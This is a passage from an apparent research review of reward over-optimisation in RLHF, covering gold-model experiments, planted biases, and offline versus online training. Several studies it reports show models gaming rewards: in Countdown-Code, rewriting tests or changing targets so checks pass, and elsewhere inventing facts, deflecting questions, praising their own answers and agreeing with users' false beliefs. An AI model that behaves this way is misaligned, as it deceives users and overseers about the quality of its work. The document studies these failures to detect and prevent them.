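In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared systematic and random errors in the reward. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain access decisions, such as why a system blocked a request. A program can calculate exactly which conditions decide each case, so the true score of an explanation is known. Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a flawed score that did not penalise irrelevant conditions lowered the true score to 0.667, while the flawed score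 reached 0.940. One explanation from late in training listed eight conditions when only three decided the case. Random errors in reading the listed conditions weakened the learning but did not lead the model to add irrelevant conditions. The size of the damage from the flawed score varied between set-ups, but its direction was the same in all ten replications. The experiment used no preference labels, so all of this damage came from error in the reward.

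### Relabelling the policy's own responses

If over-optimisation comes from extrapolation, labelling the policy's new responses should reduce it. This is a clean test because the gold model applies the same standard to new and old responses. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that if a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new proxy each time, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, covering the distance to the old peak in four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.79 to 4.28. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up across rounds.

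*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and 1,000 newly labelled instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting point once divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. This happened even when each proxy was trained only on the newest labels, so a larger dataset cannot be the whole explanation. The source of the labelled responses also mattered, as would be expected if the proxies' errors came from extrapolation. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best.

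The gains levelled off after three rounds, however, and some over-optimisation remained. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor instead of restarting often failed to recover. In one such series, the average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. The benefit therefore depends heavily on stopping each round in time. This is consistent with the formula, which assumes short rounds.

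Reward model error can also return quickly after it is corrected. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger expert model supplied the reference scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

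### Finding out what the exploit is

A falling gold score shows that training has done harm, but not whether the policy pads its answers, flatters users or invents facts. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) added tests for specific behaviours. They labelled 111,515 pairs with the average of two gold models and trained proxies on samples of these pairs, some from a Qwen base model and others from a Llama one. For reinforcement learning, they chose one Qwen proxy and one Llama proxy that were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs.

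The two proxies led to opposite behaviour. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. This deflection is the clearer effect of training, because before training the policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of tests but left only 10% and 21% of questions unanswered. Correct answers fell from 41% to 21% for one policy trained against the Llama proxy and from 35% to 2% for the other.

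Both proxies learned from the same source of labels, so the difference must come from reward model error. That error may not come from the base model alone, because the Qwen proxy needed far fewer pairs to reach the same accuracy.

Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from finished responses and rescored them with the proxy and gold models to find which features earned the undeserved reward. When a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match. Under the Llama proxy, it accounted for at most 4%. All their removal rules together explained between 6% and 30% of the unmatched gain, depending on the pairing. Adding length raised the total to at most half, so at least half remained unexplained even though the gold reward was available for every response.

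With a modest KL penalty, the gold score in these runs levelled off instead of falling as it had in the original curves, even though 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. A developer who waited for the gold score to drop would have missed the problem. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% early in training to 39% at the end. Independent, normally distributed noise would have kept this share constant, so the policy was finding errors of another kind.

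### Flaws in the gold model

The gold model is also a learned reward model and has errors of its own. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a gold model with 8 billion parameters that matched 75.2% of held-out human preferences. Because people often disagree with each other, this figure doesn't show how many of the mismatches are errors by the gold model.

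Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy do the most damage to the experiment. If both score a stock phrase too highly, a policy that overuses the phrase raises both scores, and the exploit looks like an improvement. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) acknowledge this risk in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a study of creative writing in which the gold model, the proxies and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family. In one setting, when a policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The gold model also rated stories from policies trained with one type of proxy above stories from policies trained with another. A different Qwen3 judge chose the first group's stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

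The design also leaves out human biases, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. A gold model trained on human comparisons may have learned people's preference for long answers, in which case the experiment counts length as quality. Dataset bias is therefore zero only relative to the gold model. The experiment doesn't measure how biased real preference data is, or what share of a deployed model's exploits comes from the labels.

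### Choosing a gold measure

Other measures can replace a learned gold model or serve as a check on it, but each has blind spots.

| Gold measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Loss of quality in any response | Flaws it shares with the proxy |
| Answer checker | Wrong final answers | Padding, tone and faulty reasoning |
| Human ratings | Faults that raters notice | Exploits that appeal to raters |
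| Separate judge model or benchmark | Errors peculiar to the gold model | Flaws common to most models, and behaviour outside the test |

An answer checker is a program that verifies a final result, such as the answer to a math problem. It avoids the learned errors of a gold model but measures only part of quality. When Arunkumar and colleagues scored explanations by the final decision alone, the score separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones no better than chance. A policy trained on this score soon reached a perfect score and then learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. Checkers can also be wrong about the answer itself. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Rajan's finding that an incorrect patch can pass in 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

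Using human ratings as the measure of true reward brings the raters' biases into the measurement. In *AlpacaFarm*, best-of-16 selection increased the average response length from 278 to 570 characters, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators preferred longer responses. If the same kind of people label the training data and judge the result, an exploit learned from their biases looks like a gain in quality. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses human ratings of 1,600 existing summaries to estimate how the average rating would change if summaries that a proxy scores highly became slightly more likely. This requires no learned gold model, but it covers only small amounts of optimisation and only summaries that people have already rated.

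A learned gold model should at least be stronger than the proxy, and researchers should compare the two on the policy's own responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Every 50 training steps, the researchers measured how often the proxy and gold models ranked pairs of the policy's current responses in the same order. Agreement on a fixed test set is a poor substitute for this measurement. Raychev and colleagues found that a proxy with 79.2% agreement with the gold labels trained a policy that the gold model rated higher than the one trained with a later version of that proxy, which had 82.3% agreement.

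The gold score must also stay out of training if it is to serve as a neutral measure. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues checked randomly chosen responses during training by replacing the proxy score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the proxy score was much too high. Since the policy was now partly optimising the gold reward, they evaluated it with two judge models from another family instead. According to these judges, the trained policy beat the starting policy 66.6% of the time without the checks and 71.4% of the time when a fifth of the responses were checked.

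## Experiments that plant a known bias in the labels or in the reward

Labels from a gold model contain no human bias, but researchers can plant a known bias in training. They pick a feature with no value, such as a stock phrase, and make training reward it. If the trained model then overuses the phrase, they know the planted bias caused it.

Researchers can test how a preference passes from labels to reward model to policy by planting the bias in the preference data. The labels then favour a chosen feature, the reward model learns to favour it too, and the resulting exploit is inherited from the labels. To test whether a policy finds an error already in the reward, they can instead leave the labels alone and add a bonus for the feature to the live reward while the policy trains. This error doesn't come from the labels, so the policy has to discover it by producing the feature and earning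 the bonus.

### Planting in the preference data

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an early, simple version of this experiment in *InfAlign*, first released in December 2024. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in a helpfulness dataset and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of preferred responses in a harmlessness dataset. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase instead. A reward model that had learned to rely on the phrase would be less accurate on these pairs.

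The experiment tested a correction called calibration, which replaces each raw score with the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate on the reversed set. This is puzzling because Balashankar and colleagues also prove that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so exact calibration can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. The gain must come from something else, perhaps the approximation they used in practice.

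Their method also doesn't create dataset bias in the sense used here. People had already chosen the preferred responses before the phrases were added, and labellers who cared only about quality would have given the same labels. The phrase was confounded with quality, so a reward model that favours "Sure" after this training is making an error. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) likewise found in *Alignment Tampering* that a reward model came to favour a planted feature that the labeller did not favour, and that the effect disappeared once the feature no longer accompanied better responses.

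Researchers need pairs that differ only in one feature to plant a real preference for it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made such pairs by taking responses that contained bold text or lists and removing the formatting. They always labeled the formatted version as the preferred one. They added small amounts of these pairs to a dataset of about 71,600 comparisons, from which they had deleted every sample with bold text or lists. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture, then counted how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of the same kind.

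| Planted share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The smallest dose, about 100 planted pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 percentage points, and a dose ten times larger added only 8 more. The preference for bold text rose slightly at first, then jumped between doses of 0.35% and 0.70%. The size of the learned preference therefore depends on the feature as well as the number of planted pairs.

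By the definitions used here, the reward models learned less of the bias than the labels contained, so these results are not amplification, even though less than 1% of the data produced a strong bias. The rest of the data contained no bold text or lists, so nothing in it contradicted the planted pairs. Wherever formatting differed, the formatted version won every time. The planted labels therefore implied an infinite score gap, which no reward model can learn. The same was true of the labels in the original gold-model design.

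A test for amplification would need planted pairs in which the feature wins only some of the time. Suppose researchers add 1,000 matched pairs and let the bold version win 60% of them. As in the padding example, the label-implied gap is then 0.405, and a reward model that learns a larger gap has amplified the preference. Detecting this requires measuring the size of the score gaps, because the percentages in the table show only how often one response outscored the other, not by how much. Researchers could also vary both the number of planted pairs and the strength of the preference in them. Zhang and colleagues varied only the number.

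### The controls that a planted bias needs

An arm with no planted bias shows what the reward model would have favoured anyway. In the formatting experiment, the reward model trained without planted pairs preferred bold text 57.5% of the time, although its training data contained no bold text. With 200 test pairs, a model with no preference would choose bold text between 43% and 57% of the time in about 95% of tests, so this result is only just outside the range expected by chance. If the preference is real, it must come from something other than labels on bold text, such as the base model.

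The unplanted arm mattered even more when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train policies. For each prompt, the starting policy wrote five responses, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. Every resulting policy used more bold text and more lists than the starting policy, including the one trained with the unplanted reward model. That reward model had almost no preference for lists in matched pairs, so the policy may have learned to write lists because better answers tended to contain them. The effect of the planted pairs therefore has to be measured as the difference between the planted and unplanted arms, because a comparison with the starting policy would also include the increase that occurred without planting.

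If the learned preference rises steadily across training runs with increasing doses of planted bias, an unrelated difference between two runs is a less likely explanation. The doses should start at zero, and the dataset size should stay constant so that the amount of training doesn't change with the dose.

A reversed test set, in which the planted phrase appears in the rejected responses, is necessary because an ordinary test set usually has the same planted correlation as the training data. Suppose a reward model is 75% accurate on pairs without the phrase, its score gaps are normally distributed, and the phrase adds 0.93 standard deviations to a response's lead. If the phrase appears in the preferred response of every test pair, accuracy rises to about 95%, and the flaw looks like an improvement. If it appears in every rejected response instead, accuracy falls to 40%. The accuracy without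 the phrase is also needed, because a generally poor reward model could score low on the reversed set too.

The phrase must also add no value to responses in the reversed set. "Sure" probably adds none, but a refusal at the start of a harmful response may make it somewhat less harmful, or at least more confusing. Some of the accuracy lost on the harmlessness data could then come from reasonable judgements about the changed responses.

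A placebo feature is a second feature that appears as often as the planted one but wins and loses equally often. If the reward model comes to favour the placebo as well, the cause is not the planted preference, and may be familiarity or how researchers edited the responses. The formatting experiment has no placebo feature. Checking whether planting a preference for bold text also changed the preference for lists would have been an easy approximation, but where only one pattern was planted, the results cover only that pattern.

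### Planting a false belief in the prompt

In the part of their experiment they call "bias injection", Shapira and colleagues put a user's mistaken belief in the prompt and checked whether existing reward models preferred answers that agreed with it. They did not plant a bias in the labels or rewards. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the model answered first, and the user then objected and asked whether it was sure. The questions came from collections with known answers, such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

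For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses generated to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer.

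They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. A separate policy generated N responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best. A larger N increased agreement with the false belief on prompts where the average gap had favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. This is consistent with the covariance theorem in the same paper, but the test is not very demanding because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The result does show that a gap measured on one model's responses carried over to another model's.

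The experiment shows that these reward models are wrong on many prompts, but no labellers compared the same responses, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from dataset bias and how much from reward model error. The agreeing and correcting responses also differed in more than agreement. The instruction to support the user may have made responses warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

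A neutral prompt could serve as a partial control. The dataset includes a version of each question without the user's belief, so researchers could score the same factual claims under both versions. If a reward model prefers the wrong answer even when no user has suggested it, that preference is a factual error rather than sycophancy. Researchers would count as sycophancy only the amount by which adding the user's belief raises the wrong answer's score relative to the right answer's. This would identify the behaviour more precisely, but finding its cause would still require data on the labellers' choices.

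### Planting a bonus in the live reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors directly in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, imitates a common way of training on open-ended tasks, in which a language model acts as the judge and scores each response against a list of criteria. CHERRL uses two judges. One gives an ordinary score, which they call clean. The other only checks for a chosen feature and returns b = 1 if it is present and b = 0 if not. The policy trains on

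reward = clean score + α · b

where α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean score is roughly on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bonus is worth half the scale. The two scores differ only by the bonus, which means that the average gap between them is α times the exploit prevalence. A gap of 0.10 means that one response in five shows the feature.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and tried four features on each in separate runs, for a total of eight settings. The features were certain words or phrases, a polite or reassuring closing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed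 format such as a three-part structure.

Six of the eight produced exploitation. The researchers defined its start as the first training step where the score gap was large enough and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring responses. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
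|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Following instructions | Polite closing | none | not reported |
| Health questions | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health questions | Fixed format | none | not reported |

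Four of the six onsets hardly depended on the thresholds. For certain words in the instruction task, the onset ranged from step 115 to step 161 depending on the threshold, because some responses used the words before the exploit became stable. For the fixed format, it ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the behaviour spread gradually.

These exploits had no source in preference labels, so the policy discovered them. But a reward model that had learned the same bonus from biased labels would have trained the same policy, so CHERRL can't show how to recognise an exploit's source from the policy's behaviour. It does show which errors a policy exploits, how soon, and how much harm this does.

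The arm without a planted bias was again needed, this time to measure how much the exploits hurt performance. After ordinary training on health questions, the model's score on a health benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for certain words, it rose only to 44.4, and with the bonus for polite closings, to 43.2. A developer who compared these two models only with their starting point would have seen a small improvement and missed that the exploit had removed most of the gain from ordinary training. Self-praise did more harm, lowering the score to 36.1.

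The clean score is not a gold reward as defined here, because the policy optimises it too. If the clean judge has biases of its own, the policy can exploit them without any bonus, and the gap between the two scores will not show it. Wang and colleagues compared the clean judge's scores with those of two of the authors at 24 sampled points in training and found an average difference of 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is fairly close, but training could exploit small errors in a consistent direction. The separate benchmarks are a useful check, though their judges can share the clean judge's biases. On a general benchmark scored by a language model, the self-praising model trained to follow instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus.

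### Why a policy may miss an available error

In the two settings without exploitation, the bonus was available for the whole run, but the policy did not learn to collect it. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite closings are rare in instruction-following responses, that the fixed format is rare in answers to health questions, and that the policy might have found both with longer training, which they did not run.

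The theory of ideal training predicts exploitation in all eight settings. Adding a bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(α/τ) relative to the best policy without one. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a feature's frequency from one in 10,000 responses to 69%. But a training run that samples 8,000 responses has a 45% chance of never producing such a rare feature, in which case the policy can't learn from the bonus.

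This limits what developers can conclude from a policy's behaviour. A policy may be trained on a flawed reward without learning to exploit the flaw. Two reward models may also contain the same error even though only one of the resulting policies exploits it. To compare the errors, developers have to test the reward models directly, for example by adding the feature to a response and scoring it again.

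Wang and colleagues use overlap with real success to explain the timing of the six errors that the policy did find. They measured this overlap with an odds ratio during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. The ratio is the odds of the feature among responses with a clean score above 0.5, divided by its odds among the other responses. A value of 1 means no association. Self-praise had a value of 0.53, so if 10% of unsuccessful responses praised themselves, only about 5.6% of successful ones would.

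Within each task, features with a higher odds ratio always came earlier. The proposed mechanism is plausible. If a feature often accompanies good responses, training for quality makes it more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Training for quality discourages features that mostly accompany bad responses.

Six runs are little evidence for such a rule, and further runs with other bonus sizes fit it less well. With a bonus of 0.3, certain words in health answers had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, while the fixed format in the other task had a higher ratio, 0.88, but an onset at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the higher ratio again went with the later onset. The ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and the onsets were at steps 70 and 262. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relation holds at every bonus size, but these figures support it only within a task, if at all.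 They also don't report odds ratios for the two settings without exploitation, which would have been the most informative test. Overlap with success doesn't measure how common a feature is, and a very rare feature could be hard to find even if it always accompanied good responses.

The size of the bonus had a more consistent effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of exploitation from step 133 to step 70 for certain words and from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed format. Once exploitation had started, the difficulty of the feature seemed to matter more. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format needed about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other features but only 66%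 with the fixed format.

### Demonstrations that lead a policy to an error

Training data can also help a policy find an error in the reward without affecting the reward itself. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a file with the test that checks it, and returns both. It can solve the problem honestly by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

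The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. Training also gave a small reward for correct formatting. A response that passes the test without solving the problem is a hack. The error in the reward is the same in every run because the test always accepts an edited file.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual game. This is another case where the reward had an error that most policies did not find.

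They then added a fine-tuning step before reinforcement learning, training the models that had not hacked on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They kept every solution that passed its test, and about 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B now learned to hack during reinforcement learning and did so more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to hack, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

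For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a further run separates the effect of the hacks from the effect of fine-tuning as such:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Responses that hack |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks only | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning with the hacks removed, then reinforcement learning | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks, then reinforcement learning | 96% |

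Neither the demonstrations nor the faulty reward produced the exploit alone, so their contributions can't be split into percentages. Removing either would have prevented nearly all of the hacking. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for detected hacks from the reward, hacking fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at the game. A developer who had fixed only the demonstrations or only the reward could easily have concluded that it was the sole cause.

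The planted examples here are demonstrations to imitate, not preference labels, and they were not used to train the reward, so the result does not measure dataset bias. It does call for caution when comparing datasets, because a dataset can change which reward errors a policy finds without changing the errors themselves.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data for three smaller models. Each fine-tuning set had 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started earlier when the share was larger. In Llama-3.2-3B, it eventually reached about 80% at every share. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at around 45% to 52% with the two higher ones.

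They conclude that the proportion of hacks is the cause, but the dataset's size was fixed, so the number of hacks rose with the proportion, from 100 to 400. Comparison with the larger dataset favours the proportion. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. However, the two experiments also differ in the amount of honest training.

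The series also lacks an arm with no hacks, so it can't show whether 5% of hacks made Qwen2.5-3B worse than clean fine-tuning would have. This matters a great deal for that model because reinforcement learning alone had already taken it to about 60%, more than it reached after fine-tuning with any dose of hacks. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may have protected it, with the hacks only weakening the protection.

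The form of an exploit may indicate its source. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen demonstrations, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking on its own, never changed the test and always changed the target. If this generalised, developers could suspect the training data when an exploit closely matches examples in it. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. The form of an exploit is also likely to be less informative on new tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, the models that had learned to rewrite tests instead wrote answers that fitted only the visible test cases.

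### Whether planted features resemble natural ones

A planted phrase is easier to study than most natural exploits because it has no legitimate use. Removing it doesn't make a response worse, and any reward for it is an error. But some questions need a long answer, so rewarding length is not always an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. A method that works well on a planted phrase may therefore do harm when applied to length.

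Planted preferences also tend to be stronger and rarer than natural ones. In the formatting experiment, the planted feature was always preferred but appeared in at most about 2% of the data. Natural skews are usually weak preferences spread over many pairs, which preference models then magnify, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Planted and natural biases can lead to similar final preferences even if the models learned them in different ways. The reward model with 0.70% planted pairs preferred bold text 88% of the time, and five of the six public preference models that Zhang and colleagues tested did so between 77.5% and 99.25% of the time.

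The reward-side experiments differ in how natural they are. CHERRL's features come from biases that others have found in language-model judges, and policies have learned to praise themselves in ordinary training too. The bonus is less realistic because it is large, applies equally to good and bad responses, and does not change as the policy moves away from its starting point. An extrapolation error would appear only on unusual responses, so CHERRL provides little evidence about how policies find such errors. *Countdown-Code* is closer to practice, because o4-mini produced the hacks without being asked and an ordinary filter let them through. The researchers set the proportion of hacks by hand only in the dose series.

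Planted biases are better for testing an attribution method than for estimating how often each cause occurs. If a method cannot identify a planted bias, there is little reason to trust it on a natural one. Wang and colleagues used CHERRL to test automated detectors that had access to the responses and the total reward but not the separate bonus. Their best detector, a language-model agent that could search the training records, placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. Naming the exploit was harder. For self-praise in health answers, a version of the agent built on a different model placed the onset at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the exploit as a formatting template.

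## Offline and online training on the same preference data

Planting a bias requires control over the labels or the reward. Developers who find an exploit in a real model usually have only a preference dataset with unknown biases, but they can train on it in two ways. Offline training, such as DPO, fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs. Online training fits a reward model to the same pairs and uses it to score new responses that the policy generates during training.

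Comparing offline and online runs can suggest whether an exploit came from the preference data or from reward model error, but either conclusion can be wrong. An offline policy learns only from labelled responses, so any exploit it picks up should come from the labels. An online policy can also produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly. This suggests that an exploit found in both runs was inherited from the labels, and that one found only in the online run was discovered through reward model error.

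### When the two runs should agree

Under ideal conditions the comparison cannot separate the causes at all, according to a theorem by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The argument is short. DPO picks the policy π̂ whose implicit reward best fits the labels. Suppose that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same set of scores. Fitting it to the same labels is then the same problem with the same solution:

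r̂ = τ · log(π̂ / π_ref)

The best policy for this reward is proportional to π_ref · e^(r̂/τ), which is π̂ again. Online training therefore reaches the same policy that DPO finds directly, so any exploit, inherited or discovered, appears in both runs or in neither.

The result holds for any number of labelled pairs, even if they cover only a few kinds of response. But it assumes perfect optimisation, and if several policies fit the labels equally well, it guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions.

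Offline and online runs do differ in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise text, and online training did better than offline training even though both used DPO, the same data and the same starting model. They suggest that a function that judges summaries is simpler to learn than one that writes them, and that online training only has to search among policies that are best for some simple score. If this is right, a difference between the runs partly reflects which scores are easy to learn. A simple score may track quality well, but it may also rely on length, so we can't tell from this explanation which run to trust about a particular exploit.

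### A comparison at equal KL divergence

The most detailed comparison dates from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, adapted the gold-reward design to four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, they proceeded as follows:

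1. They trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. A preference model takes two responses and predicts which one wins, instead of scoring each separately.
2. For the offline run, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For the online run, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the winner, and the policy trained on the result.
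4. They measured how often the gold model preferred each policy's responses to those of a fixed, strong policy, and plotted this win rate against the KL divergence.

Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model, drew on the same prompts and used the same loss, IPO. If h is the implicit-reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response divided by τ, the IPO loss for one pair is

(τh − 1/2)²

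Widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss a little. IPO's loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap, h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 at the τ of 0.1 that Tang and colleagues normally used.

With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally had a higher win rate, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The online run used one fixed configuration, while the offline results came from several learning rates and penalties and from runs of up to 20,000 steps instead of 4,000, so better tuning doesn't explain the online advantage.

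The labels came from the gold model, so neither run could inherit a bias from the dataset, yet both over-optimised. This contradicts the first half of the simple inference. The higher online win rate also fits poorly with the idea that online training mainly adds newly discovered exploits. Only the online policy could exploit the proxy's errors on new responses, yet it did better than the offline policy at the same KL divergence when judged by the gold model.

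Tang and colleagues measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs produced by the online policy, and agreement fell as the policy moved away from the original data. They consider this a partial explanation for the over-optimisation in the online run. The drop is consistent with extrapolation error, but accuracy can also fall because the pairs become harder to rank. Suppose that the quality gaps within pairs and the proxy's errors about those gaps are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The proxy then picks the better response 75% of the time. If training makes the policy's responses more alike and halves the spread of the quality gaps, accuracy drops to 65%, although the errors are no larger. Comparing the size of the proxy's errors as well as its accuracy would distinguish the two explanations.

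Tang and colleagues also mention one flaw that online training exploited. Their proxy tended to favour a response because of its position in the pair. They had randomised the order during the proxy's training, so the labels should not have taught it this preference, but some of it remained, and the online policy could easily exploit it. They removed the problem by running the proxy on both orders and comparing the results. This is a clear case of reward model error, but it provides little evidence of how well the two-run comparison works, because the offline run used no proxy and so had no such flaw to exploit. Tang and colleagues also do not describe the unintended behaviour that resulted or count how often it occurred.

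### The replay run

Online training differs from offline training in that its data contains different responses, the proxy labels them, and the policy trains on them in the order it generated them. To test whether the wider range of responses explains online training's advantage, Tang and colleagues added a replay run. They saved every pair from the online run with the proxy's label, shuffled the pairs, and trained a fresh policy on them offline. They took the idea from an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which one reinforcement learning agent learned passively from data that another had collected.

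Without shuffling, a replay should reproduce the online run exactly, because the same starting model receives the same batches in the same order. Tang and colleagues confirmed this up to small numerical differences, but only after great effort. One or two missing batches, or the same text split into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically. Researchers who check whether an exploit appears in one run but not another should repeat each run several times, because differences this small may determine which exploit a policy learns.

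With the data shuffled, the replay run did little better than ordinary offline training on most datasets, so the range of responses alone did not explain the online advantage. The order of the data also mattered, but performance dropped only when the shuffling was extensive.

On the Chatbot Arena data, however, the replay run came much closer to the online run. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the winning response in each pair, the replay run matched the online run well over the range of KL divergence that it covered. Larger policies also narrowed the gap on two of the three datasets tested. The result that coverage is not enough may therefore apply mainly to contrastive losses such as IPO and to small models.

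*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning off-policy when the responses come from outside the current policy, including from its earlier versions, and on-policy when the current policy has just written them. This distinction helps to explain the effect of order. A shuffled replay is off-policy throughout. At the start, many of its pairs contain responses that the policy would hardly ever write, and by the end many come from an earlier stage of training.

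Further tests by Tang and colleagues fit this account. They generated pairs with the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, so closeness to the policy mattered more than response quality for offline learning.

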